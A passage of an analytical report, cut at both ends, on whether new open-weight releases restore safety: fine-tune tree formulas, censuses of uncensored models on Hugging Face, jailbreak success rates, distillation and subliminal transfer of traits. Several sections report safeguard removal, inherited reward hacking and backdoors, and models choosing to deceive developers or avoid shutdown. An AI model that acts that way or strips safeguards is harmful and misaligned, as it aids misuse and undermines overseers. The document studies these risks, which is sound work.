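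The recorded trees allow a rough test of the depth formula. With *m* set to 0.786 to match the share of fine-tunes at depth one, the formula predicts 16.8% at depth two and 4.6% at depth three or more. The counts from Laufer and colleagues give 15.7% and 5.7%. The real trees therefore have somewhat more models at depth three or more than random choice would produce, perhaps because some developers keep refining their own work.

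The difference hardly affects the average. With δ at 0.1, the average is also about 88% when we use the recorded depths and count all deeper models as depth three. Even if those deeper models had no safeguards left, the average would be 83%.

A more serious departure from random choice is that developers concentrate on a few parents, as they did in IBM's Granite family. If popularity is unrelated to safety, this doesn't bias the model's prediction, but it makes the outcome for any one family much less certain. A single popular fine-tune can pass its safety losses on to hundreds of other models, so the family's average safety can depend heavily on how carefully that fine-tune was made.

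### If the loss isn't constant

The formula needs only the average loss, so it still works when losses vary at random from step to step. This matters because the public fine-tunes that Han and Takahashi examined range from models for coding and calling software tools to guardrail models, and their makers used at least six training methods.

A systematic difference in loss between the first and later steps does affect the average. If the first step removes a fraction δ₁ and each later step removes δ₂, the average share kept becomes m(1 − δ₁) / [1 − (1 − m)(1 − δ₂)]. Llama-3-8B-Instruct lost 18% of its remaining safety in the first round of fine-tuning and 9% in the second. With those rates, the average is 80% when *m* is 0.79 and 60% when *m* is 0.2. Applying the first-round loss to every step gives 78% and 48%. Assuming constant loss therefore makes little difference for shallow trees, but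 it makes deep ones look considerably less safe than the experiments suggest.

The loss may also depend on who chooses which parent. A developer who wants fewer refusals may pick a model that already refuses little and then weaken it further. The steps are then not independent, and using a better average in the formula doesn't correct for this.

### If developers prefer less restricted models

In Muller's ratchet, selection slows the buildup of harmful mutations because individuals with more of them leave fewer offspring. On a model hub, selection could speed up the loss of safeguards, since some users want models without them and developers may build on those models because they are popular.

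To see how much this could matter, go back to all-or-nothing losses, and suppose that a model without safeguards is three times as likely as an intact one to be chosen as a parent. If x is the share of derivatives that are intact, it settles where

x = (1 − δ) [m + (1 − m) · x / (x + 3(1 − x))]

With δ at 0.1 and *m* at 0.79, this preference lowers the intact share from 88% to 83%. With *m* at 0.2, the share falls from 64% to 25%. Selection acts only on developers who build on derivatives, so it has little effect when the direct-start share is high. Even if those developers always chose a parent with no safeguards, the intact share could not fall below m(1 − δ), or 71% with *m* at 0.79.

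This partly answers the blogger bturtel's argument that selection will favour models that refuse less. Shallow trees limit how far such a preference can spread through descent, but users can still download the least restricted models, and developers can still start from the least restricted release.

Some evidence suggests that models without safeguards attract more copies. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) identified 3,471 original uncensored models on Hugging Face and found that other accounts had repackaged each one 2.4 times on average. The 192 originals from one producer, huihui-ai, had about 1,800 compressed copies, or roughly nine each. By comparison, derivatives in a tree without merges average fewer than one child each, because each indirect derivative is the child of exactly one other derivative.

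That comparison exaggerates the preference, since the average derivative may itself be a compressed copy, and compressed copies almost never have derivatives of their own. Repackaging a model also removes no further safeguards, and it reflects demand for running the model more than for training it. Merges are better evidence that developers build on uncensored models, but 10a Labs found only 547 merges. A fair test would compare uncensored models with ordinary fine-tunes of similar age and popularity, but nobody seems to have done one.

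### If some models matter more than others

The formula counts every derivative once, however many users it has, but many models seem to have hardly any audience. *Learning From the Best* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that in February 2026 the hub had 967,002 repositories that were at least six months old and at least 300 mebibytes in size. Only 66,909 of them, about 7%, had two or more likes.

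Weighting by use would better estimate what people encounter, but the result depends on the measure of use. Among the models that Wu and colleagues kept, the rank correlation between likes and monthly downloads was only 0.36.

The average weighted by use could be higher or lower than the formula's. Suppose unmodified releases account for 80% of use, and derivatives that keep 88% of their safeguards account for the rest. The average across all use is then about 98%. If half of the derivatives' use goes to models with no safeguards, the average drops to 89%, even if those models are a tiny fraction of the repositories.

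## Deliberate removal of safeguards after each release

A shallow family tree limits unintended loss of safeguards, but anyone who wants to remove them can do so in one derivation step, starting from any release. When a laboratory publishes a more capable model, somebody can strip its safeguards and upload the result, so people looking for an unrestricted model get a more capable one too. This is the most serious objection to the idea that new releases reset safety, and it has more data behind it than the concern that safeguards erode over long lines of descent.

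### A census of uncensored models

10a Labs searched Hugging Face for repositories published between January 2024 and early March 2026. The team used 55 search terms, including Chinese and Japanese ones, and also collected everything that 15 prolific accounts had published. OpenAI's GPT-5 then sorted the 17,727 candidates and rejected about 30% as false positives. The remaining 12,360 repositories consisted of 3,471 original uncensored models, 8,164 compressed copies of such models, 547 merges and 178 harmful training datasets.

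Nobody checked GPT-5's labels against human judgement, so the error rate is unknown. The labels also depend on what uploaders write about their models, and an attempt to remove safeguards can fail, as one apparently did in Han and Takahashi's audit. The census is therefore best read as a count of models that people published as uncensored.

Production rose sharply in November 2025, after a free tool automated work that had required some expertise. People published about 89 originals a month in the 22 months before and about 338 a month in the four and a half months after. The number of accounts that had ever produced one grew from roughly 640 to more than 1,055.

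The tool probably doesn't explain the whole increase. It accounted for 54% of new originals in early 2026, which leaves about 155 a month from other methods, still well above the earlier monthly average of 89. Some of those uploaders may have used the tool without mentioning it, since a fifth of all originals have no information about how they were made. The earlier average also covers almost two years, and production may already have been rising towards the end of that period.

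For the reset argument, the share of new releases that get uncensored versions matters more than the total number of those versions. One producer published uncensored versions from 72 model families in 79 days, or about one family every 26 hours. By Bhandari and colleagues' count, 52 models accounted for 80% of all fine-tunes. A family can include several models, so the two numbers aren't directly comparable, but one hobbyist could plausibly uncensor every release that matters for a refresh.

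People who remove safeguards have also moved to newer releases, much as other developers have. Models of Chinese origin were the source for 1% of new uncensored repositories in early 2024 and 55% in the second quarter of 2025, and the share has since stayed between 43% and 51%. Most of that growth came from Alibaba's Qwen, which was becoming the most popular starting point for ordinary derivatives over the same period. 10a Labs thinks producers choose Qwen because it is widely used, not because it is Chinese.

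Most of the models they publish are much smaller than frontier models, though. The largest group, 41% of all entries, consists of models with three to eight billion parameters, which can run on a laptop or an ordinary graphics card.

### Why the counts differ

An earlier study, *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025), found 11,598 uncensored models on Hugging Face, more than three times the number of originals in the 10a Labs census. The researchers collected 17,104 candidates and trained a classifier on models whose status they already knew. They then used it to judge the rest from their descriptions and their links to other models and datasets. They also ran 84 of the models the classifier had identified as uncensored, which answered 69% of harmful prompts on average, compared with 23% for 22 models with safeguards.

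| Source | Data from | What it counts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | July 2025 | Language models without effective safeguards, including compressed copies | 11,598 |
| *Uncensored AI in the Wild* | 2025 | Repositories of models modified to bypass safeguards | 8,608 |
| 10a Labs | March 2026 | Deliberately uncensored models, compressed copies, merges and harmful datasets | 12,360 |
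| Stokel-Walker | July 2026 | Models with one of three common labels for uncensored models | over 6,500 |

Most of the difference comes from compressed copies. Lin and colleagues' total includes 8,647 of them and falls to 2,951 without them. The equivalent figure from 10a Labs, which counts originals and merges, is 4,018. The number of uncensored models therefore seems to have grown between the two studies, even though the later study's headline total is lower.

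The definitions differ as well. 10a Labs counts only models whose safeguards somebody intentionally removed, while Lin and colleagues also include models that never had any. The most downloaded model on Lin and colleagues' list, with about 20 million downloads, is Mistral-7B-v0.1, an official pretrained model that nobody had modified to remove safeguards. Their data also go back to March 2022, whereas the later 10a Labs census starts in 2024 but includes the surge that followed automation.

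The other two totals are less informative. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025) reports 8,608 repositories, which falls between the other studies' totals with and without compressed copies. Stokel-Walker's *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (2026), published in the AI newsletter Transformer, gives a count of 6,500 that covers only models with particular labels. Many uncensored models don't carry those labels, so although this total is the most recent and the smallest of the four, it isn't evidence of a decline.

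The recent surge looks less dramatic in monthly figures. By March 2025, Lin and colleagues were finding 872 new uncensored models a month, most of them presumably compressed copies. The 10a Labs data peaked at between 879 and 1,077 a month in early 2026. If the two definitions are at all comparable, automation greatly increased the number of originals but increased total uploads far less.

### How soon an uncensored version appears

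No study seems to have measured the delay between release and removal across a representative set of models, but published dates allow estimates for three major releases of 2026.

| Release | Weights public | Uncensored version | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 (Google) | 2 April | 2 April | same day |
| GLM-5.3 (Z.ai) | 28 August | 31 August | three days |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot) | 4 November | by 11 November | a week at most |

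The Gemma date comes from the online catalogue of Featherless (2026), a company that runs open models for customers. Such dates sometimes record when somebody created a page, not when the finished model was ready, so the true delay may have been a little longer. For Kimi, the only firm date is the publication date of Stokel-Walker's article, which mentions a version advertised as unrestricted. That version could have appeared several days before the article.

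GLM-5.3 is the most telling case because its developer had tried to prepare for misuse. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai announced the model in mid-August but withheld the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards. KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026) says the weights were posted on Hugging Face on Friday 28 August. According to 商傳媒's *AI安全擔憂之際 Abliteration反其道推「不說不」模型* (2026), a start-up called Abliteration launched a version with the refusals removed the following Monday, so the extra safety work had delayed the uncensored version by about two weeks.

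These three releases attracted a lot of attention, and less popular ones may wait longer for uncensored versions. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (2026) examined ten releases and found that all but OLMo-2-32B already had public uncensored versions. The researchers then uploaded five uncensored versions of that model to Hugging Face, behind a form that records who asks for access but approves everyone. For four of the other nine releases, nobody tested whether the public versions had stopped refusing, so the count is again based on models described as uncensored.

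Even if an uncensored version took a few weeks to appear, ordinary developers would take much longer to adopt the release. On Bhandari and colleagues' fitted curve, fine-tunes of OPT-125M accumulated fastest in the fourth and fifth months. For a popular release today, an uncensored version is likely to be available before most ordinary derivatives exist.

### What the newer models add

KIberblick reproduces Z.ai's own comparison of GLM-5.3 with GLM-5.2. The score for finding security flaws rose from 77.2 to 84.5, and the score on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can exploit such flaws, rose from 24.4 to 54.4. Anyone who replaced an uncensored GLM-5.2 with an uncensored GLM-5.3 would get most or all of that improvement, if removing the refusals did little damage to the model's abilities.

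GLM-5.3 was risky even before anyone removed its safeguards. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, tested it for Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai. Using simple techniques, they got past the official version's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. Stokel-Walker reports a separate test in which the model complied with every harmful request once its restrictions were gone. Removing safeguards makes the biggest difference when they worked well to begin with, so much of the added risk from GLM-5.3 came with the release itself.

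KIberblick estimates that GLM-5.3 needs at least 217 gigabytes of memory, far more than a typical home computer has, but users don't need their own hardware if a company runs the model for them. Abliteration aims its version at work that other models refuse, including offensive cybersecurity, though it says the model still won't produce text about child sexual abuse or self-harm. 商傳媒 quotes Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who objected that American companies were commercialising dangerous capabilities without any oversight.

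### Copies that outlast the original

Deleting an uncensored model from its maker's account doesn't delete the compressed copies that other people publish under their own names. Some copies are also available from Ollama, a separate service for downloading models and running them on your own machine. 10a Labs argues that this redistribution, more than the original uploads, keeps uncensored models available.

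Only 24% of producers also redistribute models. There are many producers, and 61% of them have published just one uncensored model, whereas three accounts made 52% of the compressed copies. The largest of the three published 2,905 copies, or 36% of the total, and takes requests from the public.

The argument was partially tested when the second-largest redistributor's profile and models disappeared from Hugging Face after 10a Labs collected its data. That account had published 936 compressed copies, 11% of the total. 10a Labs says the models survive as copies elsewhere, which is plausible, but it doesn't report how many of the 936 a user could still find.

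Not every uncensored model has copies to fall back on. Excluding huihui-ai's heavily copied models lowers the average from 2.4 copies per original to about 1.9, and many originals could easily have none.

Lin and colleagues provide firmer evidence. They searched five other hosting sites for the models they had found on Hugging Face, and 3,826 of them (33%) were on at least one. Most of these were on OpenCSG and ModelScope, which Hugging Face doesn't control. The search matched account and model names, so it would have missed renamed copies.

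Removal can still be worthwhile. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes removal from the main hosting sites as a significant barrier to many casual malicious users, though it accepts that a motivated person can get a deleted model from another site or from somebody's hard drive. Redistribution is so concentrated that acting against a few large accounts would affect more copies than acting against hundreds of individual producers. It is less clear how long the effect would last, since other accounts could start converting the same models.

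### What the hub prohibits and what it removes

Hugging Face's content policy bans models designed to disrupt computer systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. Stokel-Walker points out that a model without safeguards isn't necessarily designed to do any of these things. According to ConductAtlas' *hugging face content policy*, uploaders must also reduce the risk that others will use their content to produce child sexual exploitation or pro-terror material, and the company can decide when to remove content or suspend accounts. Whether a model is allowed therefore depends largely on how its maker describes its purpose.

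Enforcement has been uneven. In early October 2026, Hugging Face took down a version of GLM-5.3 that its maker had advertised for offensive cyber operations. In November, the account that had posted it was still offering another uncensored version, which users could download after accepting some conditions. Its maker claimed that it refused only 7.5% of harmful requests. Stokel-Walker also found models from other accounts that were openly marketed for cyberattacks and still available. Hugging Face did not answer questions about why it had removed one model and left the others.

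In 2025, Lin and colleagues found that Hugging Face intervened only after users reported a model. About 16.5% of the uncensored models in their data carried a notice that the content was not for all audiences, but the notice doesn't prevent downloads.

Experts disagree about what the hub should do. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that determined criminals could remove the safeguards themselves, but that this is very different from offering finished models to everybody. *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現* (何, 2026) reports that Woodward also sees a defensive use for these models, because security professionals need to investigate vulnerabilities. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops removal software, says most of the demand comes from legitimate research. Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics and games technology, thinks the benefits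 don't outweigh the risks. None of them offers data on who downloads these models, so it is hard to know how much harm stricter enforcement would prevent.

### Whether applications move to newer models

A new uncensored model adds little risk if nobody uses it. 10a Labs searched GitHub and identified 1,643 applications that use or recommend uncensored models. It classified 411 of them (25%) as explicitly malicious and the rest as ambiguous.

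Dolphin, a family of uncensored models, powers 499 of these applications, or 30%. 10a Labs attributes this mainly to convenience, since Ollama offers Dolphin by default and developers can add it with a single command. The number of new applications also began to accelerate in mid-2025, as Ollama matured and several months before automation increased the supply of models. Ease of installation seems to influence developers more than the number of new models does.

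The Dolphin family has many versions, so its share doesn't prove a preference for old models. Dolphin's creator made at least one version on commission for the AI company Venice.ai, and other accounts have since published 73 compressed copies of that version. The count also includes applications that their developers may have abandoned long ago.

Lin and colleagues have better evidence of delay. They identified the models behind 52 commercial web applications in 2025, and the most common uncensored one, MythoMax-L2-13b, appeared in 18 of them. It is based on Llama 2, which Meta released two years earlier. Six applications used a version of Dolphin built on Mixtral, a model from December 2023. Most of the 52 offered more than one model, so some users may have been choosing newer ones.

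Applications therefore seem to adopt new uncensored models slowly, which weakens the objection somewhat. But the data on applications end in early 2026, before any of the three releases in the table of delays. They also cover only software that people publish or advertise. An attacker who wants the most capable model can download it directly, and would appear in neither study.

### A small minority, and not drift

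Supporters of the reset view can reply that uncensored models are rare. Excluding datasets, the 10a Labs census contains 12,182 models, or about 0.5% of the 2.56 million that Wei and colleagues found on the hub in February 2026. They would make up about 2% of the roughly 620,000 derivatives in Wei and colleagues' network, which is a fairer comparison. If 2% of derivatives have no safeguards left and the rest keep 88%, as in the earlier calculation, deliberate removal lowers the overall average only from 88% to about 86%.

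Weighting by downloads could give a different answer, but the available figures are misleading. Lin and colleagues report an average of 15,461 downloads per uncensored model. Ten models account for nearly half of the total, and seven of those are Mistral, GPT-Neo or GPT-J models from their original developers. The models deliberately stripped of safeguards must have far fewer downloads than the average implies.

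The other reply is that deliberate removal isn't drift. People who remove safeguards on purpose would do so however deep the model family trees were, so the census isn't evidence that safeguards erode by accident.

The distinction between deliberate and unintended loss of safeguards is harder to maintain for descendants of uncensored models. Lin and colleagues tested a small sample of merged models, which answered 66% of harmful prompts, compared with 62% for their parent models. A developer who chooses an uncensored parent only for its writing style will probably still pass on its lack of refusals. Deliberately removing safeguards from one model can therefore cause unintended losses in many others, though the small number of merges in the census suggests that this is still uncommon.

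The objection therefore leaves the claim about averages mostly intact. But a high average does little to reduce the risk of cyberattacks, because an attacker needs only one capable model that doesn't refuse. Frequent new releases increase that risk, since each one raises the capability of the best uncensored model available, usually within days.

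## What a new release inherits from earlier models

Laboratories make many new releases partly out of earlier models, so these releases are not the fresh starts that the idea of a safety reset depends on. A laboratory may continue training an old checkpoint (a saved copy of a model's weights), start from another laboratory's weights, or train on another model's outputs or on web pages that earlier models helped to write. The hub's records usually don't show this inheritance, which makes the release look like a fresh start.

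A release can inherit abilities in these ways without inheriting any loss of safety. The drift described so far happens in derivatives that outside developers make. It can reach a new release only if its developer uses something from those derivatives, such as their weights or text they generated.

### Old checkpoints under new version numbers

DeepSeek's V3 family shows how long one pretrained model can stay in use. The company published V3 in December 2024, after training its pretrained version, V3-Base, on 14.8 trillion tokens (words or parts of words). According to the V3.1 model card, V3.1-Base continues from the original V3 checkpoint, with 630 billion more tokens in one phase and 209 billion in another. This extra training, meant to help the model handle longer documents, used about 6% as many tokens as V3-Base's training.

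DeepSeek updated V3.1 to V3.1-Terminus in September 2025 and released V3.2-Exp a week later. Its technical report, reproduced in 52nlp's *DeepSeek V3.2 Exp技术报告英中对照版* (2025), describes continued training from a Terminus checkpoint. According to *DeepSeek-V3.2*, the only architectural change between Terminus and V3.2 was a more efficient attention mechanism, which the company added through continued training. DeepSeek (2026) dates V3.2 to December 2025 and the preview of V4 to April 2026. For about 16 months, then, the company's newest general model was either V3 or a continuation of it.

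DeepSeek also trained the reasoning model R1 from V3-Base and reused some of V3's fine-tuning data, according to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). V3 and R1 are useful to compare because they share a pretrained model but differ in their later training.

DeepSeek's V3 and R1 differ a good deal in safety. DeepSeek tested both models on 1,120 risky questions, half in Chinese and half in English, and published the results in the supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*. Without the external filter that DeepSeek can add, 17.6% of V3's replies and 25.2% of R1's were unsafe. With jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around refusals, the rates rose to 36.4% and 85.9%. Some of the gap may come from R1's written-out reasoning rather than its answers. On HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests, V3's safety score was 67%, while R1's was 35% with its reasoning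 included and 58% with it hidden.

A shared pretrained model leaves a lot of room for later training to make a release safer or less safe. A new version built on an old checkpoint keeps the old one's knowledge and perhaps some of its tendencies. DeepSeek did all the training between V3-Base and V3.2 itself, and it built V3.1 from its own checkpoint. If hobbyists' fine-tunes of V3 stopped refusing harmful requests, that change could not have carried over into V3.1's weights.

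### Another laboratory's weights

Building on another organisation's model carries more risk, since the developer may not know how that organisation trained it. Hugging Face's summer 2026 report found that most American releases above 100 billion parameters build on Chinese models, according to the AI Wire.

Some of these releases may be little more than repackaged copies. AMD and NVIDIA each published more than 200 open models in the first part of the year, partly to demonstrate their chips. If either company compressed a Chinese model to run on a particular chip, the result would presumably count as an American release. Such a copy should inherit the original's safeguards almost unchanged.

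Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a much more extensive conversion. Cursor, an American company that makes a coding tool, started from Kimi K2.5, a model with about a trillion parameters from the Chinese laboratory Moonshot. It continued pretraining the model on mostly code, briefly fine-tuned it on coding tasks, and then used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts. The reinforcement learning tasks imitated real sessions in Cursor's tool, with extra rewards for coding style and clear communication.

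Cursor chose Kimi K2.5 for its running costs, its speed, and its results on internal tests of its coding knowledge and its ability to predict Cursor's own code and track changing information. The starting model's safeguards were not among the stated criteria, which is understandable for a coding product.

It is hard to guess how much of Moonshot's safety training survives a conversion like this. Training on code weakened Llama's refusals in Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's experiments, but Cursor used far more training, of a different kind, on a much larger model. If the starting checkpoint had few safeguards, the conversion could not have removed many. Cursor can at least add external filters, because it runs Composer 2 in its own tool.

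For now, this route probably has little effect on the average derivative, because hobbyists rarely fine-tune models this large. It would matter more if laboratories began basing popular small releases on one another's instruct models without repeating the safety training.

### R1's distillations into Qwen and Llama

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Soon after finishing R1, DeepSeek fine-tuned six smaller models from the Qwen and Llama families on about 800,000 samples of R1's output. Each student takes its starting weights from Qwen or Llama and learns its new behaviour from R1.

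*Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2025) compared the six students with official instruct models of the same size and family. One Chinese-language test used multiple-choice questions to check whether a model could recognise risky content, such as discrimination. Another measured how often a model gave harmful replies to risky questions it should decline. In the table, the first figure in each pair is for the official model and the second is for R1's student.

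| Student | Recognised risky content | Harmful replies |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 1.5 billion parameters | 51.5% → 54.4% | 15.8% → 7.1% |
| Qwen, 7 billion | 70.0% → 66.5% | 7.1% → 3.0% |
| Llama, 8 billion | 69.2% → 76.5% | 3.7% → 3.0% |
| Qwen, 14 billion | 91.6% → 81.9% | 0.0% → 1.3% |
| Qwen, 32 billion | 87.7% → 82.1% | 0.0% → 0.9% |
| Llama, 70 billion | 87.4% → 82.6% | 6.9% → 3.5% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that distillation generally made the models less safe, and recognition worsened in four of the six. But harmful replies became less common in four and rose only slightly in the two that started with none. Refusal rates changed by less than five points in every case. The multiple-choice test of recognition may partly measure knowledge of Chinese social norms, so I would give more weight to the replies.

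The comparison also isn't a before-and-after test for every model. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) lists the pretrained models Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-Math-7B as the starting points of two of the students. By that account, Meta's instruct model and R1's 8-billion-parameter student were made separately from the same pretrained Llama.

The student had no documented safety-specific training, but it refused 59.4% of the risky questions, almost as many as Meta's instruct model at 60.7%. It probably learned to refuse by imitating the replies of R1, which DeepSeek had trained by reinforcement learning with a safety reward model built from 106,000 labelled prompts. Zhang and colleagues didn't test the pretrained Llama, which may already have had some tendency to refuse, but the result suggests that distillation can pass on safeguards as well as the loss of them.

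The largest student started from Llama 3.3, which already had Meta's safety training, so it is a better test of whether such training is lost. *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared the student, Llama 3.3 and R1 on four English-language benchmarks. The scores are percentages of safe responses.

| Test | Llama 3.3 | Student | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests that break laws or company policies | 52.9 | 46.0 | 51.6 |
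| Help with cyberattacks | 27.1 | 22.3 | 7.4 |
| Misuse of a code interpreter | 70.4 | 43.2 | 49.6 |
| Phishing conversations | 4.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The student was less safe than Llama 3.3 on all four tests. On the first and third it was also less safe than R1, so it had not simply moved towards its teacher's level. Zhou and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning damaged Llama's existing safeguards, which fits the pattern in ordinary fine-tuning. Zhang and colleagues found that the same student gave fewer harmful replies than the official model, which seems to conflict with these results. Language may explain the difference, since R1's samples could have improved Llama's handling of Chinese questions while weakening refusals that Meta had trained mostly in English.

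The student inherited some of R1's ability. In the phishing test, where the model tries to deceive a simulated victim, the student averaged 1.96 out of 5 for persuasion and related skills, compared with 1.61 for Llama 3.3 and 2.89 for R1. A student can therefore gain skill from its teacher while losing its starting model's safeguards, and the added skill makes that loss more dangerous.

The releaser can repair much of this damage. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned R1 and all six students on about 50,000 examples that mixed safety instructions with reasoning problems. Recognition of risky content improved by about 11 points and refusals of risky questions by about 18, with no marked loss of reasoning ability.

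Laboratories also distil their own larger models into smaller ones. Alibaba made Qwen3-8B partly by training it on outputs from its much larger Qwen3-235B-A22B, and skipped the reinforcement learning that the larger model had gone through. Developers often fine-tune small models like this one, and the safety of what they build on a new release may depend on how well that release learned its teacher's safe behaviour.

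### Traits that pass through unrelated data

R1's students could copy reasoning and refusals because both were in the text they trained on. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that a student can also inherit a trait that its training data doesn't explicitly mention, which they called subliminal learning. In their experiment, as summarised in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026), a teacher model with a strong preference for one animal generated data such as number sequences, and the researchers filtered out every explicit reference to the animal. A student trained on the remaining data came to prefer the same animal.

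The original experiments found this only when the teacher and student started from the same model. Cloud and colleagues offered a mathematical explanation. If the two start with identical weights, learning to imitate the teacher on any data tends to move the student's weights in the direction the teacher's moved, including the part of that change that created the preference. A student with different initial weights does not share this direction. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) describes later work by Schrodi and colleagues that traced most of the effect to a few positions in the data where teachers with different preferences would have chosen different tokens.

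Tang and colleagues tested the condition by varying what the teacher and student had in common. They used two families of small pretrained models, Pythia and OLMo, and repeated the number experiment with many training settings. Each student had matching controls trained on numbers from a teacher without the preference. The table shows how often a student was more likely to name the animal than every one of its controls, and the median gain among those students, in percentage points.

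| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among them |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia, same initial weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Pythia, different initial weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| OLMo, same model | 86% | 9.6 |
| OLMo, different initial weights and training text | 37% | 2.5 |
| One Pythia and one OLMo | 14% | 2.5 |

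A shared starting model makes a large difference, but transfer also occurs without one. Every row has more successes than chance would produce, and one pair of Pythia models with different initial weights and data order showed a gain of 61 points. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that a shared start is required because otherwise the student can't trace patterns in the data back to the same preference. This explains why transfer between unrelated models is usually weak, but the results show that a shared start isn't strictly required.

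The shared start mattered less in a second experiment, where the student wrote ordinary text and learned from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token. The preference passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs, including between Qwen2.5 and Qwen3. But this method gives the student much more information, including the teacher's probabilities for the animal's name. In a variant that used only the teacher's ten most likely tokens, transfer fell sharply when the researchers excluded animal names, and almost nothing passed from one Pythia model to a larger one. Developers increasingly train releases on a teacher's probabilities for the student's own text, and Qwen3-8B's training included distillation on its own outputs.

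Most of these experiments used models with only 160 million parameters and harmless preferences for animals, trees or colours. For Pythia, transfer between different models was often strongest after so much training that the student's general language ability had declined. Transfer can also be imprecise. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026), teachers that favoured one of 30 colours often made students more likely to name a related colour.

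Student models can also inherit more worrying behaviour. *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports that students trained only on number sequences tried to hack a game in 58.3% of episodes. Another experiment tested a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present. The students consistently showed the behaviour less strongly than their teachers, so a trait might weaken over several generations of this kind of training. However, one experiment with a single generation can't establish that.

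Of the releases discussed here, successive DeepSeek models come closest to meeting the shared-start condition. If V3 wrote some of the fine-tuning data that DeepSeek reused for R1, that data came from a model with the same pretrained weights as R1. R1 and its Qwen and Llama students come from different families, so hidden traits should pass less easily between them. However, Tang and colleagues cite two studies in which preferences crossed between families through filtered prose, which can carry more meaning than numbers.

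Derivatives of the same release also meet the condition. Suppose a developer uses an uncensored version of Llama to write thousands of maths solutions, checks that they are harmless, and fine-tunes the official instruct model on them. The new model might refuse less often even though nothing in the data mentions refusal. Filtering may not help much, because in Pythia, numbers resampled to match only the teacher's frequency for each number still carried 40% to 92% of the original effect. It is not known whether refusal transfers in the same way as a preference for an animal. If it does, safety losses could spread between derivatives of the same release with no recorded parent link between them.

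### Earlier models in the web data

Even a laboratory that trains a model from scratch may be learning from other companies' models. DeepSeek says it added no synthetic data when training V3-Base, but it found that some web pages in the training data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, and it acknowledges that V3-Base may have gained knowledge from them indirectly. Web pages like these can contain both refusals and harmful answers, so it is unclear whether they make a later model more or less safe.

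Text *about* AI can also affect how a model behaves. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, changing only the material about AI. They then asked each model to choose between two actions for an AI assistant, one of them misaligned, such as deceiving its developers or avoiding shutdown. The model trained on ordinary web data chose the misaligned action 45% of the time. Filtering out most discussion of AI lowered this to 31%, and adding synthetic stories about well-behaved AI lowered it to 9%. Adding stories about misbehaving AI raised it to 51%, but had no effect on a second set of questions from sources that the stories didn't cover.

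Derivatives with weakened safeguards could in principle affect future releases through the same channel, if enough of their output ended up on the web. Of the four routes, only this one could regularly carry safety losses from hobbyists' models to a laboratory that never uses those models. Nobody seems to have measured how much of the text on the web comes from these derivatives, but ordinary commercial assistants have far more users and must produce much more of it.

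### What new safety training removes

Supporters of the reset view can answer most of this by pointing out that laboratories normally safety-train each new release, so the instruct model learns to refuse again whatever the pretrained model picked up. The difference between V3 and R1 partly supports this argument, since it shows that later training can change safety a great deal. Zhang and colleagues' success in repairing the distilled models also gives it some support.

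Tice and colleagues found that such training did not erase the influence of earlier data. They gave all their models identical fine-tuning on 2.15 million conversations, including 150,000 safety examples, followed by training on pairs of better and worse replies. When told to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model first trained on ordinary web data still chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model whose earlier data also included text about well-behaved AI.

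The reverse did not hold for the model trained on extra stories about misbehaving AI. After the same later training, it was less misaligned than the model trained on ordinary web data. The researchers suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour can make it easier to correct later, but they also found that some ways of adding such stories did lasting harm. So a bad influence on a pretrained model doesn't reliably produce a worse release.

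These tests measure deception and attempts to gain power, but most of the safety examples dealt with misuse, such as requests for dangerous information. Training aimed at misuse may well restore refusal while leaving other tendencies in place. That would be consistent with the narrow reset view, which concerns refusal, but a new release could still inherit problems that refusal tests don't detect.

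Deliberately planted behaviour can be harder to remove. Gong and colleagues cite experiments in which backdoors survived later safety training. A laboratory that starts from its own clean checkpoint has little reason to worry about this, but one that builds on somebody else's weights can't assume that further refusal training will remove everything the model inherited.

Laboratories can also improve an inherited model without training a new one from scratch. Tice and colleagues got most of the benefit of their stories about well-behaved AI by adding them only in the last tenth of pretraining. DeepSeek's extra training for V3.1 was a roughly similar fraction of the original training, so a laboratory that extends an old checkpoint to handle longer documents could also use that training to make the model safer.

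## How far releasers determine the safety of the population

The laboratories that release base models determine how safe derivatives are before modification, and probably also how well the safeguards hold up afterwards. If most derivatives are one step from a release, the laboratories behind a few dozen popular releases may determine most of the population's safety. But one step can change a model a great deal, and nobody has measured how much of the variation in safety among published derivatives comes from the release and how much from the people who modified it. Newer releases aren't always safer than older ones, so they can lower the population's safety as well as raise it.

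### A small example

In a hypothetical example, releases A and B each have three derivatives, all tested for safety in the same way. A's derivatives score 75, 80 and 85 out of 100, and B's score 55, 60 and 65. The family averages are 80 and 60, and the overall average is 70.

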